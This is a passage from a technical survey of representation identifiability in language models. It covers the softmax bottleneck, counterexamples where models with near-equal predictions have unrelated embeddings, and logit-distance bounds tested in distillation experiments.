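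These exponents don't directly give the conditioning in the theorem. The theorem's matrix has one row for each complete context and has rank at most M by construction, whereas the extended matrix splits each context in two and could have a much higher rank. Averages can also hide exceptions. For example, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines approximate low rank by the average error over text that the model is likely to produce, so unusual contexts have little effect on the measure.

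### The theorem without diversity

Marconato and colleagues worked out exactly what equal distributions determine when the diversity condition fails. Let S be the space that remains when every direction perpendicular to all the token differences is removed from the span of the embeddings. Movement along such a direction changes no logit. Similarly, let T be the space that remains when every direction perpendicular to all the embeddings is removed from the span of the token differences. S and T have the same number of dimensions, k, which they call the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of the centred logit matrix over all contexts and tokens.

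Two models have equal distributions exactly when they have the same k and there are linear maps A and B, invertible between the corresponding spaces, such that

P_S f(x) = A P_S′ f′(x) for every context x, and

P_T (g(y) − g(y₀)) = B P_T′ (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every token y.

Here P_S is the projection onto S, which keeps only the part of a vector that lies in S, and the primes mark the second model. The maps A and B must also jointly preserve every logit difference. The theorem does not constrain anything outside S and T.

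One of their examples has three dimensions, with every embedding of the form (a, b, 0) and every token difference of the form (c, 0, d). Each logit difference is then ac, so S and T are both the first axis and k = 1. The second coordinate of the embedding could encode the length of the text, or nothing at all, without affecting any prediction. A probe trained on that coordinate might detect a real feature of this model, but another model with the same outputs need not have it.

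The theorem also covers models of different widths. A model with one-dimensional embeddings 2a and token differences c/2 has the same distribution as the three-dimensional model above. If both models have width M and one satisfies the diversity condition, then S and T fill the whole space and the original theorem follows.

This extension has limited use for trained models of different widths. A model that satisfies the diversity condition has k = M, so two such models with widths of 2,560 and 4,096 have different effective complexities, and their distributions can't be equal. The wider model could match the narrower one only if 1,536 of its dimensions had no effect, which would be a remarkable coincidence by Roeder and colleagues' argument about random vectors. It might come close if those dimensions had a very small effect, but a weak direction adds as much to k as a strong one, and the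 theorem requires the distributions to be exactly equal.

Marconato and colleagues see some evidence that the free components are small in practice. Researchers often plot embeddings along their directions of greatest variation and find parallel differences between related words. Large arbitrary components outside S would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that either the diversity condition happens to hold in these models or training somehow favours tidier representations.

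### When text needs more dimensions than the model has

Besides using too few of its dimensions, a model might have too few to begin with. A model of width M has a centred logit matrix of rank at most M. Centring the true log-probabilities of text gives a matrix of the same shape. If that matrix has rank greater than M, no choice of embeddings and token vectors can reproduce it. Yang and colleagues named this the softmax bottleneck in 2018. A larger network below the last layer doesn't help, because the limit comes from the length of the final vectors. *MultiHashFormer* (2026) notes that the result also covers infinite languages, since a mismatch on some finite set of contexts is enough.

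A parallelogram shows how the limit works. Suppose the vectors for "walk", "walked", "talk" and "talked" satisfy

g(walk) + g(talked) = g(walked) + g(talk).

The logits then obey the same equation in every context, so the product of the probabilities of "walk" and "talked" always equals the product for the other two. If "walk" and "talked" are equally likely in some context and no other word is possible, the model can give them no more than 25% each. Chang and McCallum describe the general problem in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. A single embedding can't be close to the vectors of all the plausible next words if the vectors of other words lie between them.

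Researchers disagree about how many dimensions text needs. Godey and colleagues counted which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens in several datasets and put the resulting probabilities in a matrix. They could halve the approximation error with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions, but it became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. However, the bottleneck limits log-probabilities, which can need far fewer dimensions than probabilities. For example, if each of 50,000 contexts is always followed by its own unique token, the probability matrix has rank 50,000. A model with M = 2 can still approximate that matrix as closely as we like if its token vectors are evenly spaced around a circle and each context's embedding points at its next token's vector and is long enough.

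*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proved that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any precision and with any vocabulary. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) extended this to several of the most likely tokens at once and showed that even a random unembedding matrix works for fairly large numbers of them.

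Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested the bottleneck on real text. Izzo calculated how often each token came next in about 84,000 contexts from the Pile, then fitted these frequencies with a logit matrix of rank 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each context's embedding could take any value and didn't have to be computed from the text. The fit came much closer to the frequencies than any Pythia model did, including the one with 12 billion parameters, so most of the models' error on these contexts came from something other than the bottleneck.

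The sample is small compared with the 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, although the sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in the corpus. Izzo leaves open whether the result would hold for more contexts. Some of the fit may also be easy to achieve, as in the circle example, because a context with only one recorded continuation needs hardly any dimensions.

Experiments on trained models seem to conflict about how much width matters. Godey and colleagues froze several models and trained new output layers of limited rank on top of them. Predictions got noticeably worse only when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters from scratch on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same network below the output layer, but the rank of that layer ranged from 32 to 4,096. The loss improved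 with every increase in rank, and the rank-4,096 model needed only 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the rank-32 model.

Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow output layer also makes training harder. Each prediction produces a correction for every logit, and the output layer has to compress tens of thousands of these corrections into M numbers before they reach the rest of the network. In five model families, the corrections lost between 95% and 99% of their size. Godey and Artzi also trained a model of width 576 on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to represent this language, but when the vocabulary had 131,072 symbols, the model failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried. So width affects both whether the optimum matches the text and whether training reaches the optimum.

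None of this makes an exact match with real text likely. The centred log-probabilities of the text would have to fit perfectly into a few thousand dimensions, down to the rarest tokens. A tiny irregularity is enough to raise the rank of a matrix and rule out such a fit, which is also why models satisfy the diversity condition so easily. Good approximations for the likely tokens, such as Izzo's, are still possible.

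Two models of the same width could still have equal distributions if both found the same best approximation, but the earlier example with three contexts, three tokens and M = 1 had several best approximations. If the contexts' frequencies were slightly unequal, some approximations would still be nearly as good as the best. Suppose each context gives its own token a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. A model with M = 2 can match this exactly. The best model with M = 1 puts two of the contexts at opposite ends of a line and the third at zero, where the model gives all three tokens equal probability. Its average excess loss is about 0.19 nats. If the contexts' frequencies are 32%, 34% and 34%, the best model puts the rarest context at zero, but putting another there instead raises the average loss by less than 0.01 nats.

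In a large model, choices like this would mostly concern the weakest directions. If we measure the error by squared differences between logits, the best approximation of rank M keeps the M directions with the largest singular values. If the singular values for real text follow a power law like the one Golowich and colleagues measured, with α = 0.56, then at M = 2,560 the singular values of the last direction kept and the first one left out differ by only about 0.02%. This is only a rough guide, because training minimises cross-entropy rather than squared error, but it suggests that two models could share their strongest directions and fill their last few dimensions differently with almost no difference in loss.

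## Can models predict almost equally well and still represent text differently?

Suppose only three tokens can follow a context. One model gives them probabilities of 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another gives them 0.998, 0.0001 and 0.0019. The KL divergence is only about 0.005 nats, because the models differ only on rare tokens. But the second token is 19 times as likely as the third in one model, and the other model reverses this ratio. The log-odds between these two tokens, which equal the difference between their logits, therefore change from +2.9 to −2.9.

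Embeddings depend on log-odds like these. Let M = 2, take the common token as the reference, and let the differences for the two rare tokens be (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both models. The embedding is then (−6.3, −9.2) in the first model and (−9.2, −6.3) in the second. For this one context, a linear map that swaps the coordinates would turn one embedding into the other.

Suppose there are many such contexts. Each model favours one rare token in half of them and the other rare token in the rest, and the first model's split is unrelated to the second's. The models then differ in half of the contexts, and their average KL divergence is about 0.0026 nats, a sixtieth of Chinchilla's excess loss under the corrected fit. Yet a context's embedding in one model gives no information about its embedding in the other, so no linear map relates them, even though both models satisfy the diversity condition.

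If we divide both rare tokens' probabilities by 1,000 and give the remainder to the common token, the KL divergence also becomes about 1,000 times smaller, but the log-odds between the rare tokens are still +2.9 or −2.9. This happens because KL divergence multiplies each log ratio by the token's probability, while the embeddings depend only on the log ratios.

### A counterexample for any number of dimensions

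Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that such pairs exist for every M of at least 2 and every vocabulary of at least M + 1 tokens. Their construction makes two models more and more confident about the same likely tokens. A small version of it needs two dimensions and four tokens:

1. In the first model, the token vectors are (ρ, 0), (0, ρ), (−ρ, 0) and (0, −ρ), so they all have length ρ. Each context has one likely next token, and its embedding has length 1 and points in the direction of that token's vector.
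2. The second model is a copy of the first with the vectors of the third and fourth tokens swapped. The embeddings of contexts that favour these tokens move too, so that each still points at its likely token.
3. The length ρ grows, while all the embeddings stay where they are.

Take a context that favours the first token. The four logits are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0 in the first model, and ρ, 0, 0 and −ρ in the second. Both models put the first token far ahead, and they differ only on the third and fourth. The KL divergence works out as

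ρ(1 − e^(−ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^(−ρ)),

and it is the same in the other contexts. It is 0.13 nats at ρ = 3, 0.015 at ρ = 6 and 0.0005 at ρ = 10.

No linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other. Contexts that favour the first two tokens have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both models, and the only linear map that leaves both vectors unchanged is the identity. But contexts that favour the third token have embedding (−1, 0) in one model and (0, −1) in the other. If all four kinds of context are equally common, the mean canonical correlation is 0.5, whatever the value of ρ.

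The general proof works the same way. Let c be the length of a context's embedding, and let δ be how much its cosine with the likely token exceeds its cosine with some other token. The other token's probability is then at most exp(−cρδ), which shrinks exponentially in ρ. The log ratio between the two models' probabilities for that token is at most 4cρ, which grows only linearly in ρ. The token's contribution to the KL divergence is therefore at most 4cρ × exp(−cρδ), which goes to zero as ρ grows. With c = 1 and δ = 0.5, this bound is 0.27 nats at ρ = 10 and 0.00004 at ρ = 30.

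Nielsen and colleagues rule out a linear map by placing two sequences of contexts, one on each side of the boundary between two tokens. The embeddings of both sequences approach the same point in the first model but different points in the second. A continuous map would send both sequences toward the same point, so no continuous map, linear or otherwise, can take the first model's embeddings to the second's.

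None of this contradicts the linear identifiability theorem. The two distributions differ at every finite ρ and become equal only in the limit, where each likely token has probability exactly 1. A softmax can't reach that limit, and the theorem's proof would fail there anyway because the logarithm of zero is not finite.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that the embeddings are not linearly related, but their theorem does not measure how far from linear the relationship is. To measure this, they ran a simulation in two dimensions. They spaced the token vectors evenly around a circle, scattered embeddings near them, and made a second model by rearranging the tokens together with their embeddings. As they increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings never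 rose above 0.001.

Both models change as ρ grows. Suppose instead that the first model stays fixed, satisfies the diversity condition and has finitely many contexts. As the KL divergence from it to a second model goes to zero, the second model's probabilities converge to the first's, and the two models' embeddings do approach a linear relationship. But the divergence constrains the log-odds of rare tokens only once it is small compared with their probabilities. Measures of closeness that give rare tokens more weight avoid this problem.

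### From KL divergence to training loss

Nielsen and colleagues also showed, as a corollary, that if each input in a dataset has only one label, two models can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero without having linearly related embeddings. In the four-token example, if the likely token is always the one that follows, both models have a loss of 0.00009 nats at ρ = 10.

The assumption of one label per input roughly fits a finite training corpus, where most long contexts occur once, so a very low training loss is not evidence that two models have similar embeddings. The three-token example is a better guide for new text, where several tokens could often come next. If the first model in that example gives the true distribution, the second model's loss is only 0.0026 nats higher.

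A small KL divergence constrains the embeddings more when the next token is uncertain. If the two rare tokens had probabilities of 0.19 and 0.01, swapping them would give a KL divergence of 0.53 nats instead of 0.005. Two models with a small KL divergence must therefore have similar log-odds between tokens that are both plausible.

However, determining an embedding takes M + 1 tokens, and they can't all be very plausible. In the Pythia model with a width of 2,560, the least likely of any 2,561 tokens has a probability of at most 0.0004, and usually far less. Changing the logit of a token with probability 0.0004 by 1 changes the predicted distribution by only about 0.0002 nats. Nielsen and colleagues likewise point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, which leaves room for large differences in representation.

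### Two image classifiers with similar losses

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in ten models trained from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each model, a standard image network called ResNet18 computed a two-dimensional embedding of the photograph, and a smaller network produced a vector for each class.

The embeddings formed a cluster for each class, but the order of the clusters varied between networks. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was 0.55.

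The two networks did not make nearly the same predictions, though. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, which is almost as large as their losses and larger than the highest value in the simulation. For comparison, giving all ten classes equal probability would give a loss of 2.3 nats. Models can have equal losses and still make very different predictions, as in the earlier example of two models that had each learned a different context. The experiment shows that training can arrange the same classes in different orders at about the same loss, which is the mechanism behind the counterexample, but it doesn't show that trained networks can have dissimilar embeddings when the KL divergence between them is near zero.

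The two-dimensional embeddings also make the effect easier to produce. On a plane, ten directions lie around a circle, so each class has only two neighbours, and most reorderings of the classes are not linear maps. In nine dimensions, ten class vectors can all be equally far apart, and any reordering is then a linear map. Language models have thousands of dimensions but much larger vocabularies, so most reorderings of their tokens would not be linear either.

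### When a model class can approximate what a theorem excludes

The counterexample fits a more general pattern, which Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, describe for nonlinear independent component analysis. There, the mixing is the unknown function f that turns the hidden sources into the observed data. Many theorems make it possible to recover the sources by restricting f to some class of functions. Buchholz and Schölkopf argue that such a theorem is brittle when three things are true:

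- Within the class, the data determine f up to a simple transformation.
- Outside the class, there is a very different function f′ that could have produced the same data.
- The class is dense, which means that its members can approximate any continuous, invertible mixing as closely as we like, including f′.

The class then contains functions arbitrarily close to f′, and the closer they are, the harder it is to distinguish their data from f's. The theorem excludes f′ but not these approximations. We could still identify f if we knew the distribution exactly, but a slight error in it might lead us to a completely different representation. Polynomials and piecewise linear functions are both dense in this way, and identifiability theorems exist for both.

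Buchholz and Schölkopf give an example with two hidden variables that follow a symmetric Gaussian distribution, a round cloud of points around the origin. Rotating each point about the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre twists the cloud into a spiral but leaves its distribution unchanged, because the cloud is equally dense in every direction. They use a piecewise linear approximation of this twist as the true mixing. Kivva and colleagues proved in 2022 that piecewise linear mixings of Gaussian variables are identifiable up to a linear map, so in theory the data determine the twist.

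They then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes data into hidden variables and decodes them again. They started it at the right answer, with the true mixing as the decoder and its inverse as the encoder. Training moved it from there to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The twist fitted the data better, but not by enough to overcome the network's tendency towards simple functions.

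This example doesn't involve next-token prediction, but the counterexample of Nielsen and colleagues follows the same pattern. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, although it can get as close to either as we like. If each context gave one token a probability of 1, the log-odds would no longer determine the embeddings, so very different arrangements of them would produce the same output. Long token vectors bring a softmax model close to that situation.

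The autoencoder's failure is one of structural identifiability. If other runs also ended at rotations or reflections of the data, their representations would agree up to a linear map, but none would have recovered the hidden variables. A preference for simple functions can therefore make models more alike while also causing them all to miss the hidden variables.

Some identifiability theorems still hold approximately under small errors. Buchholz and Schölkopf proved one for mixings that nearly preserve small distances. Functions that preserve small distances exactly are too rigid to approximate an arbitrary twist. The more functions a class can approximate, the less likely a theorem about it is to hold under small errors. This tradeoff matters for large neural networks, which are useful because they can approximate so many functions.

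### Other properties that the loss leaves open

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a similar argument about behaviour. They distinguish three ways that models with the same or nearly the same test loss can differ.

Models that predict almost equally well may still respond differently to contexts that never occur. Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every text is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. They gave the models beginnings that no text in the language could have, such as "abaa", and measured how often the finished text still had as many a's as b's. The test loss does not depend on these completions, because such beginnings have probability zero.

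Reizinger and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way with 20 different seeds, and on average these gave equal numbers in 44% of cases. Adding a penalty that favored unequal numbers lowered this to 0%, and adding one that favored equal numbers raised it to 83%. Validation losses for all three groups were between 0.020 and 0.022. The results with penalties show what the loss permits, not what ordinary training produces. But the ordinary runs also varied, from 34% to 63%, even though they differed only in their seeds.

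This limits the linear identifiability theorem as well. If two models have equal distributions only in the contexts that occur in text, the theorem relates their embeddings only in those contexts.

Models may also differ on contexts that are possible but very rare. Reizinger and colleagues proved this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They started from Xie and colleagues' theoretical model of text, in which an ideal predictor gives the right answer after enough examples. They then changed this predictor only at the end of prompts with exactly n examples, making the second most likely answer slightly more likely than the first. The KL divergence between the two predictors is at most about 0.7 nats times the probability of such a prompt, and that probability falls exponentially with n. If each further example halves the probability, the divergence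 is below a millionth of a nat at 20 examples.

The altered predictor fails after n examples but can still succeed after n − 1, because the proof changes the predictor's answers at only one prompt length. The result shows that a low KL divergence doesn't guarantee in-context learning, but it gives no reason to expect a trained model to behave this way.

Finally, models with identical outputs can have different parameters and so diverge during fine-tuning, even if they satisfy the linear identifiability theorem exactly. The two models in the earlier two-dimensional example have the same probabilities, but training changes the token vectors in proportion to the embeddings, so the next training step affects the two models differently.

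### Would training find such models?

Nielsen and colleagues chose the vectors in their counterexample by hand, and their theorem allows the embedding to be any function that an arbitrarily large network could compute. Training explores only some of these functions, and it has inductive biases, meaning that it tends to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that these biases select models capable of in-context learning, which appears even in small transformers whose loss is not especially close to the minimum.

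The ten CIFAR-10 networks also had much in common, with cats next to dogs and automobiles next to trucks in all of them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating such similar classes would make the predictions worse, while other classes could go in several equally good places. Similar constraints may apply to language models. If "cat" and "dog" are both plausible in many contexts, the embeddings of those contexts must give both tokens high logits, which rules out many rearrangements.

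However, training can produce such pairs. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities, usually by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher, so their predictions can end up closer than those of independently trained networks. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues reported that students trained this way can match a teacher's predictions without preserving the linear structure of its representations. On one image dataset, a linear probe could separate certain attributes in the teacher's embeddings but not in the student's. The attributes remained separable in a student trained to match the teacher's logits, which suggests that the choice of loss was the problem. These were image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models.

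The most direct evidence would come from language models that differ only in their seed. Researchers could train such models closer and closer to the optimum, measuring the KL divergence between their predictions and the linear similarity of their embeddings in the same contexts. If similarity stayed low as the divergence approached zero, training would be producing pairs of models like those in the theorem. If similarity rose steadily, something other than a small KL divergence would have to explain why. Researchers should report the results for strong and weak directions separately.

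Researchers could also search for such pairs deliberately by training a second model to match the first model's probabilities while penalising any linear similarity between their embeddings. Reizinger and colleagues similarly used an extra penalty to change how their models completed impossible texts. If the penalty made the embeddings dissimilar while barely increasing the KL divergence between the models' predictions, this would show that real networks can represent such pairs. Researchers could then continue training without the penalty. If the second model's embeddings became more linearly similar to the first's, that would be evidence of an inductive bias strong enough to make models agree. If they stayed dissimilar, the agreement between ordinary runs would depend on where training starts.

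## What kind of closeness guarantees similar representations?

Two models can have a small KL divergence but very different embeddings, because KL divergence gives unlikely tokens little weight. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares log-probabilities without this weighting, and proved that models close in this distance have similar representations. The logit distance, introduced in 2026, is simpler and has more useful guarantees. Ordinary training minimises neither distance, so the guarantees help only if two models happen to be close or were trained to be.

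### The log-likelihood variance distance

The log-likelihood variance distance compares two models' log-probabilities across contexts, using a fixed reference token y₀. For every other token y, it divides each model's log-probabilities of y and y₀ by the standard deviation, across contexts, of that model's log-odds between the two tokens. It then subtracts one model's scaled log-probabilities from the other's and measures how much the differences vary across contexts. If the differences are constant, the two models' log-odds between y and y₀ rise and fall together. The distance is the largest variation over the tokens.

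A matching term swaps the roles of contexts and tokens. Two more terms compare the standard deviations themselves, so that the distance is zero only when the distributions are equal. Nielsen and colleagues gave these two terms a weight of 0.00001 in their experiments.

They proved that if this distance is at most ε, a dissimilarity score for the two models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the embeddings. The score can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings and about 0.0002 for a language model of width 2,560.

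The distance detects differences that KL divergence misses. In the earlier simulation with increasingly long token vectors, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero. For the two CIFAR-10 networks with reordered classes, the distance was about 1.55, so the theorem's upper bound on their dissimilarity is 6.2, which is too high to exclude any possible value.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained small classifiers on points in a plane, with 20 seeds for each network width from 16 to 256 neurons. Wider networks were closer to one another under this distance and had more similar representations, even where the bound was above 1. The measured dissimilarity grew more slowly than the bound, so the distance seems to indicate similarity better than the theorem can prove.

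### How logit distance works

Write u(x, y) for the centred logit that one model gives token y in context x, and u′(x, y) for the other model's. The logit distance d is defined by

d² = average over contexts x of Σ (u(x, y) − u′(x, y))²,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For a single context, statisticians call this the Aitchison distance and use it to compare sets of proportions. It can also be written in terms of log-odds: take every ordered pair of tokens, square the difference between the two models' log-odds for that pair, add up the results and divide by twice the vocabulary size. A pair of very unlikely tokens counts as much as a pair of likely ones.

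In the earlier example, one model gives two rare tokens probabilities of 0.0019 and 0.0001, and the other model swaps these probabilities. The models' centred logits for the two tokens differ by 2.94 and −2.94, so d² is 17.3 for this context and d is about 4.2. Making both tokens 1,000 times rarer leaves d unchanged.

Because the definition sums squared differences over the vocabulary, a value of d that looks large can be harmless. If two models share a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and their logits differ by about 0.1 on each token, then d² is about 500 and d is about 22.

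Logit distance is a metric, so it is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that its square is at least twice the KL divergence, so models with a small logit distance make nearly the same predictions.

### From similar logits to similar embeddings

The main theorem of Nielsen and colleagues gives a lower bound on the similarity of the embeddings:

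mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ).

If the model satisfies the diversity condition, its centred logits vary across contexts along M perpendicular directions, and μ is the smallest variance along any of these directions. When d is zero, the score is 1, as the exact theorem requires. The same bound holds for the token vectors.

The proof compares two ways of predicting the first model's logits from the second model's embeddings. The second model's own logits are one such prediction, because they are a linear function of its embeddings, and their mean squared error is d². Linear regression finds the best linear prediction, so its error can't be larger than d². But regression can't recover whatever part of the first model's embeddings is uncorrelated with the second's. Where a canonical correlation is ρ, a share 1 − ρ² of the variance is out of reach. Adding up these losses gives

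Σ (1 − ρᵢ²) μᵢ ≤ d²,

where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations and the μᵢ are the variances of the logits along the M directions, both listed from largest to smallest. Replacing every μᵢ by the smallest one gives the simpler bound on the mean.

The full inequality gives a stronger guarantee for high-variance directions than the simple bound does. Suppose M = 2, the variances are 100 and 1, and d² = 1. The simple bound guarantees only a mean canonical correlation of 0.5. The full inequality implies that the larger correlation is at least 0.995, though the other could be zero.

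Golowich and colleagues measured a power law that gives a rough estimate of how close two language models would have to be. They found that the i-th singular value of a logit matrix falls as 1/i^0.56, so variances fall as 1/i^1.12. If this held for the theorem's logits, Mμ would be about 7% of the total variance of the logits at a width of 2,560. The bound would then be above zero if d² were below 7% of the total variance, and it would guarantee a score of 0.9 if d² were below 0.7%. These figures are only a guide because the measured matrix isn't the one in the theorem, but the requirement seems demanding rather than impossible.

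The inequality also covers models of different widths. If the first model has 4,096 dimensions and the second has 2,560, the 1,536 missing correlations count as zero, so d² must be at least the sum of the first model's 1,536 smallest variances. Under the same power law, that sum is about 3% of the total. The exact theorem shows only that two such models can't have equal distributions if both satisfy the diversity condition, whereas the inequality gives a minimum distance between them.

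For embeddings, the regression argument also works with only part of the vocabulary, provided that the differences between those tokens span the space and that we centre the logits and compute d² and the variances within that set. We could therefore leave out tokens that a model has hardly ever seen, but we can't keep only the plausible ones, because spanning the space takes at least M + 1 tokens.

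### A measure that is zero only for equivalent models

A mean canonical correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee that two models are equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional model that has five tokens. They make a second model by rotating all the embeddings 45 degrees anticlockwise and all the token vectors 45 degrees clockwise. The score is 1 for both the embeddings and the token vectors, but the rotations don't cancel, and the most likely token changes in many contexts.

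In the identifiability theorem, one matrix A must relate both the embeddings and the token vectors. Nielsen and colleagues therefore built a dissimilarity measure around that matrix:

1. Choose a reference token and M other tokens.
2. Compute A = L⁻¹L′ from the two models' token differences, as in the theorem's proof.
3. Find the average squared distance between f(x) and A f′(x) over contexts.
4. Average the result over every possible choice of tokens, and take the square root.

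If the distributions are equal, every choice gives the same A, so the dissimilarity is zero. Conversely, a dissimilarity of zero implies equal distributions. This requires L to be invertible for every choice of tokens, which is stricter than the diversity condition, although random vectors satisfy it with probability one. With 100 tokens and M = 50, there are about 5 × 10³⁰ choices, so in practice one can only sample them.

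Logit distance controls this measure too:

dissimilarity ≤ √(2M/(k − 1)) × d/σ,

where k is the number of tokens and σ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices L. In the earlier example of badly conditioned token vectors, σ is about 0.0071, so a logit distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the dissimilarity is at most 2.

The worst choice of tokens determines σ. If two tokens have nearly identical vectors, any L that includes both has a tiny singular value, and the bound becomes useless even if all the other vectors are well spread out. The bound on mean canonical correlation is less fragile because it uses all the logits together.

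The dissimilarity also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Doubling the first model's embeddings and halving its token vectors doubles the dissimilarity without changing the model's predictions. The dissimilarity is therefore best for comparing several models with one fixed model, as in the distillation experiments below.

### Why a small KL divergence still isn't enough

The counterexamples with a tiny KL divergence rely on tokens whose probability approaches zero. We might hope to rule them out by setting a floor. Suppose that both models give every token a probability of at least τ in every context, with τ below 1/3. Nielsen and colleagues proved that

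d² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

A small KL divergence then implies a small logit distance, and through it similar embeddings, but the factor multiplying the KL divergence is huge. With 50,000 tokens, the probabilities in a context average 1/50,000, so τ can't be higher than that. At that value, the logarithm of τ is about −10.8 and the factor is about 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats then guarantees only that the squared logit distance d² is below about 234,000. This allows an error of around 2.2 in each of the 50,000 logits, enough to change a token's relative probability ninefold. Under the power law above, the lower bound on mean canonical correlation would be positive only if a typical logit had a standard deviation of more than 8 across contexts.

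Even this is too generous, because a model could have a floor of 1/50,000 only by giving every token the same probability in every context. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a billion, the factor is about 1.7 trillion. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the bound is then weaker than the limit that follows from the floor alone. With that floor, no two log-probabilities can differ by more than 20.7, which keeps d² below about 21 million.

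Guaranteeing a typical logit error of 0.1 would require a KL divergence below about 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats in the impossible best case, and below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats with a probability floor of one in a billion. By comparison, Chinchilla's estimated excess loss under the corrected fit was 0.16 nats.

A better proof couldn't improve this bound much. Suppose one model gives a rare token probability 2τ, the other gives it τ, and both give the remaining probability to one common token. The log ratio for the rare token is 0.69 however small τ is, while the KL divergence is only about 0.39τ. Any bound of this kind must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/τ. Nielsen and colleagues showed that the problem remains when the divergence is measured in the other direction or averaged over both directions.

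### How quickly could more data help?

Neither Roeder and colleagues nor Nielsen and colleagues give a finite-sample rate, which would bound the error after a given number of training examples.

A simple case shows why the rate would depend so heavily on rare tokens. Suppose a context occurs n times and we estimate a token's probability p by counting how often the token follows it. The error in the token's log-probability is roughly 1/√(np). Reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 1,000 occurrences of the context if p is 0.1, but 100 million if p is one in a million. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in both cases, but for the same n it is much larger for the rarer token.

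Language models do better than counting because they share information between contexts, but we don't know how much better. More data can't help with tokens that can never follow a given context. Their true log-probability is minus infinity, so any softmax model is infinitely far from the truth in logit distance. Two models can still be close to each other, but only if they give these tokens similar logits, and the training text gives almost no information about what those logits should be.

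### Training students to match logits

Distillation avoids the shortage of data on rare tokens by training the student on the teacher's entire distribution for each input, instead of one sampled answer. The training loss determines whether the student learns the unlikely part of that distribution.

Nielsen and colleagues compared three losses: the KL divergence from the teacher, the squared logit distance, and the sum of the absolute differences between logits, which tends to make training more stable. They used three datasets:

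- An artificial set of points in a plane with seven labels, and two-dimensional embeddings.
- CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 50-dimensional embeddings. The teacher and student networks had different sizes.
- SUB, a collection of computer-generated bird images in 33 classes, with ten-dimensional embeddings. Each image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a particular crest colour. The teachers learned both the classes and the attributes, but the students only imitated the teachers' class predictions.

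They trained five teachers for each dataset and five students for each combination of teacher and loss. The table gives average results on test images. Attribute accuracy is the accuracy of a linear probe on the embeddings.

| Dataset | Model | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Dissimilarity to teacher | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Teacher | 99.9% | – | – | – |
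| Artificial | KL student | 99.9% | – | 49.5 | 0.58 |
| Artificial | Absolute logit student | 99.9% | – | 1.44 | 0.999 |
| Artificial | Squared logit student | 99.9% | – | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher | 54.0% | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL student | 48.0% | – | 87.6 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit student | 49.2% | – | 4.56 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit student | 49.3% | – | 0.66 | 0.76 |
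| SUB | Teacher | 91% | 92% | – | – |
| SUB | KL student | 93% | 6% | 3,100 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Absolute logit student | 92% | 75% | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| SUB | Squared logit student | 92% | 72% | 1.6 | 0.99 |

On the bird images, the KL students classified birds slightly better than their teachers did, but a probe could identify the attribute in only 6% of cases, when guessing would give 3%. The students that matched logits kept most of the attributes without training on them, so the scores that the teachers gave to unlikely classes must have contained information about the attributes. The KL students still did very poorly on attributes when their embeddings were made narrower, at every width from 2 to 10.

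A theorem in the same work shows how matching logits can preserve an attribute. Because the token vectors span the space, we can rewrite a linear probe on the teacher's embeddings as a weighted sum of the teacher's logits, then apply the same weights to the student's logits. This gives a probe on the student's embeddings whose scores differ from the original probe's by at most the logit distance times a number that depends on the size of the weights. An attribute that strongly affects the logits needs only small weights, so the student preserves it well, but one in a direction that barely affects the logits may need very large weights, which make the bound too loose to guarantee much.

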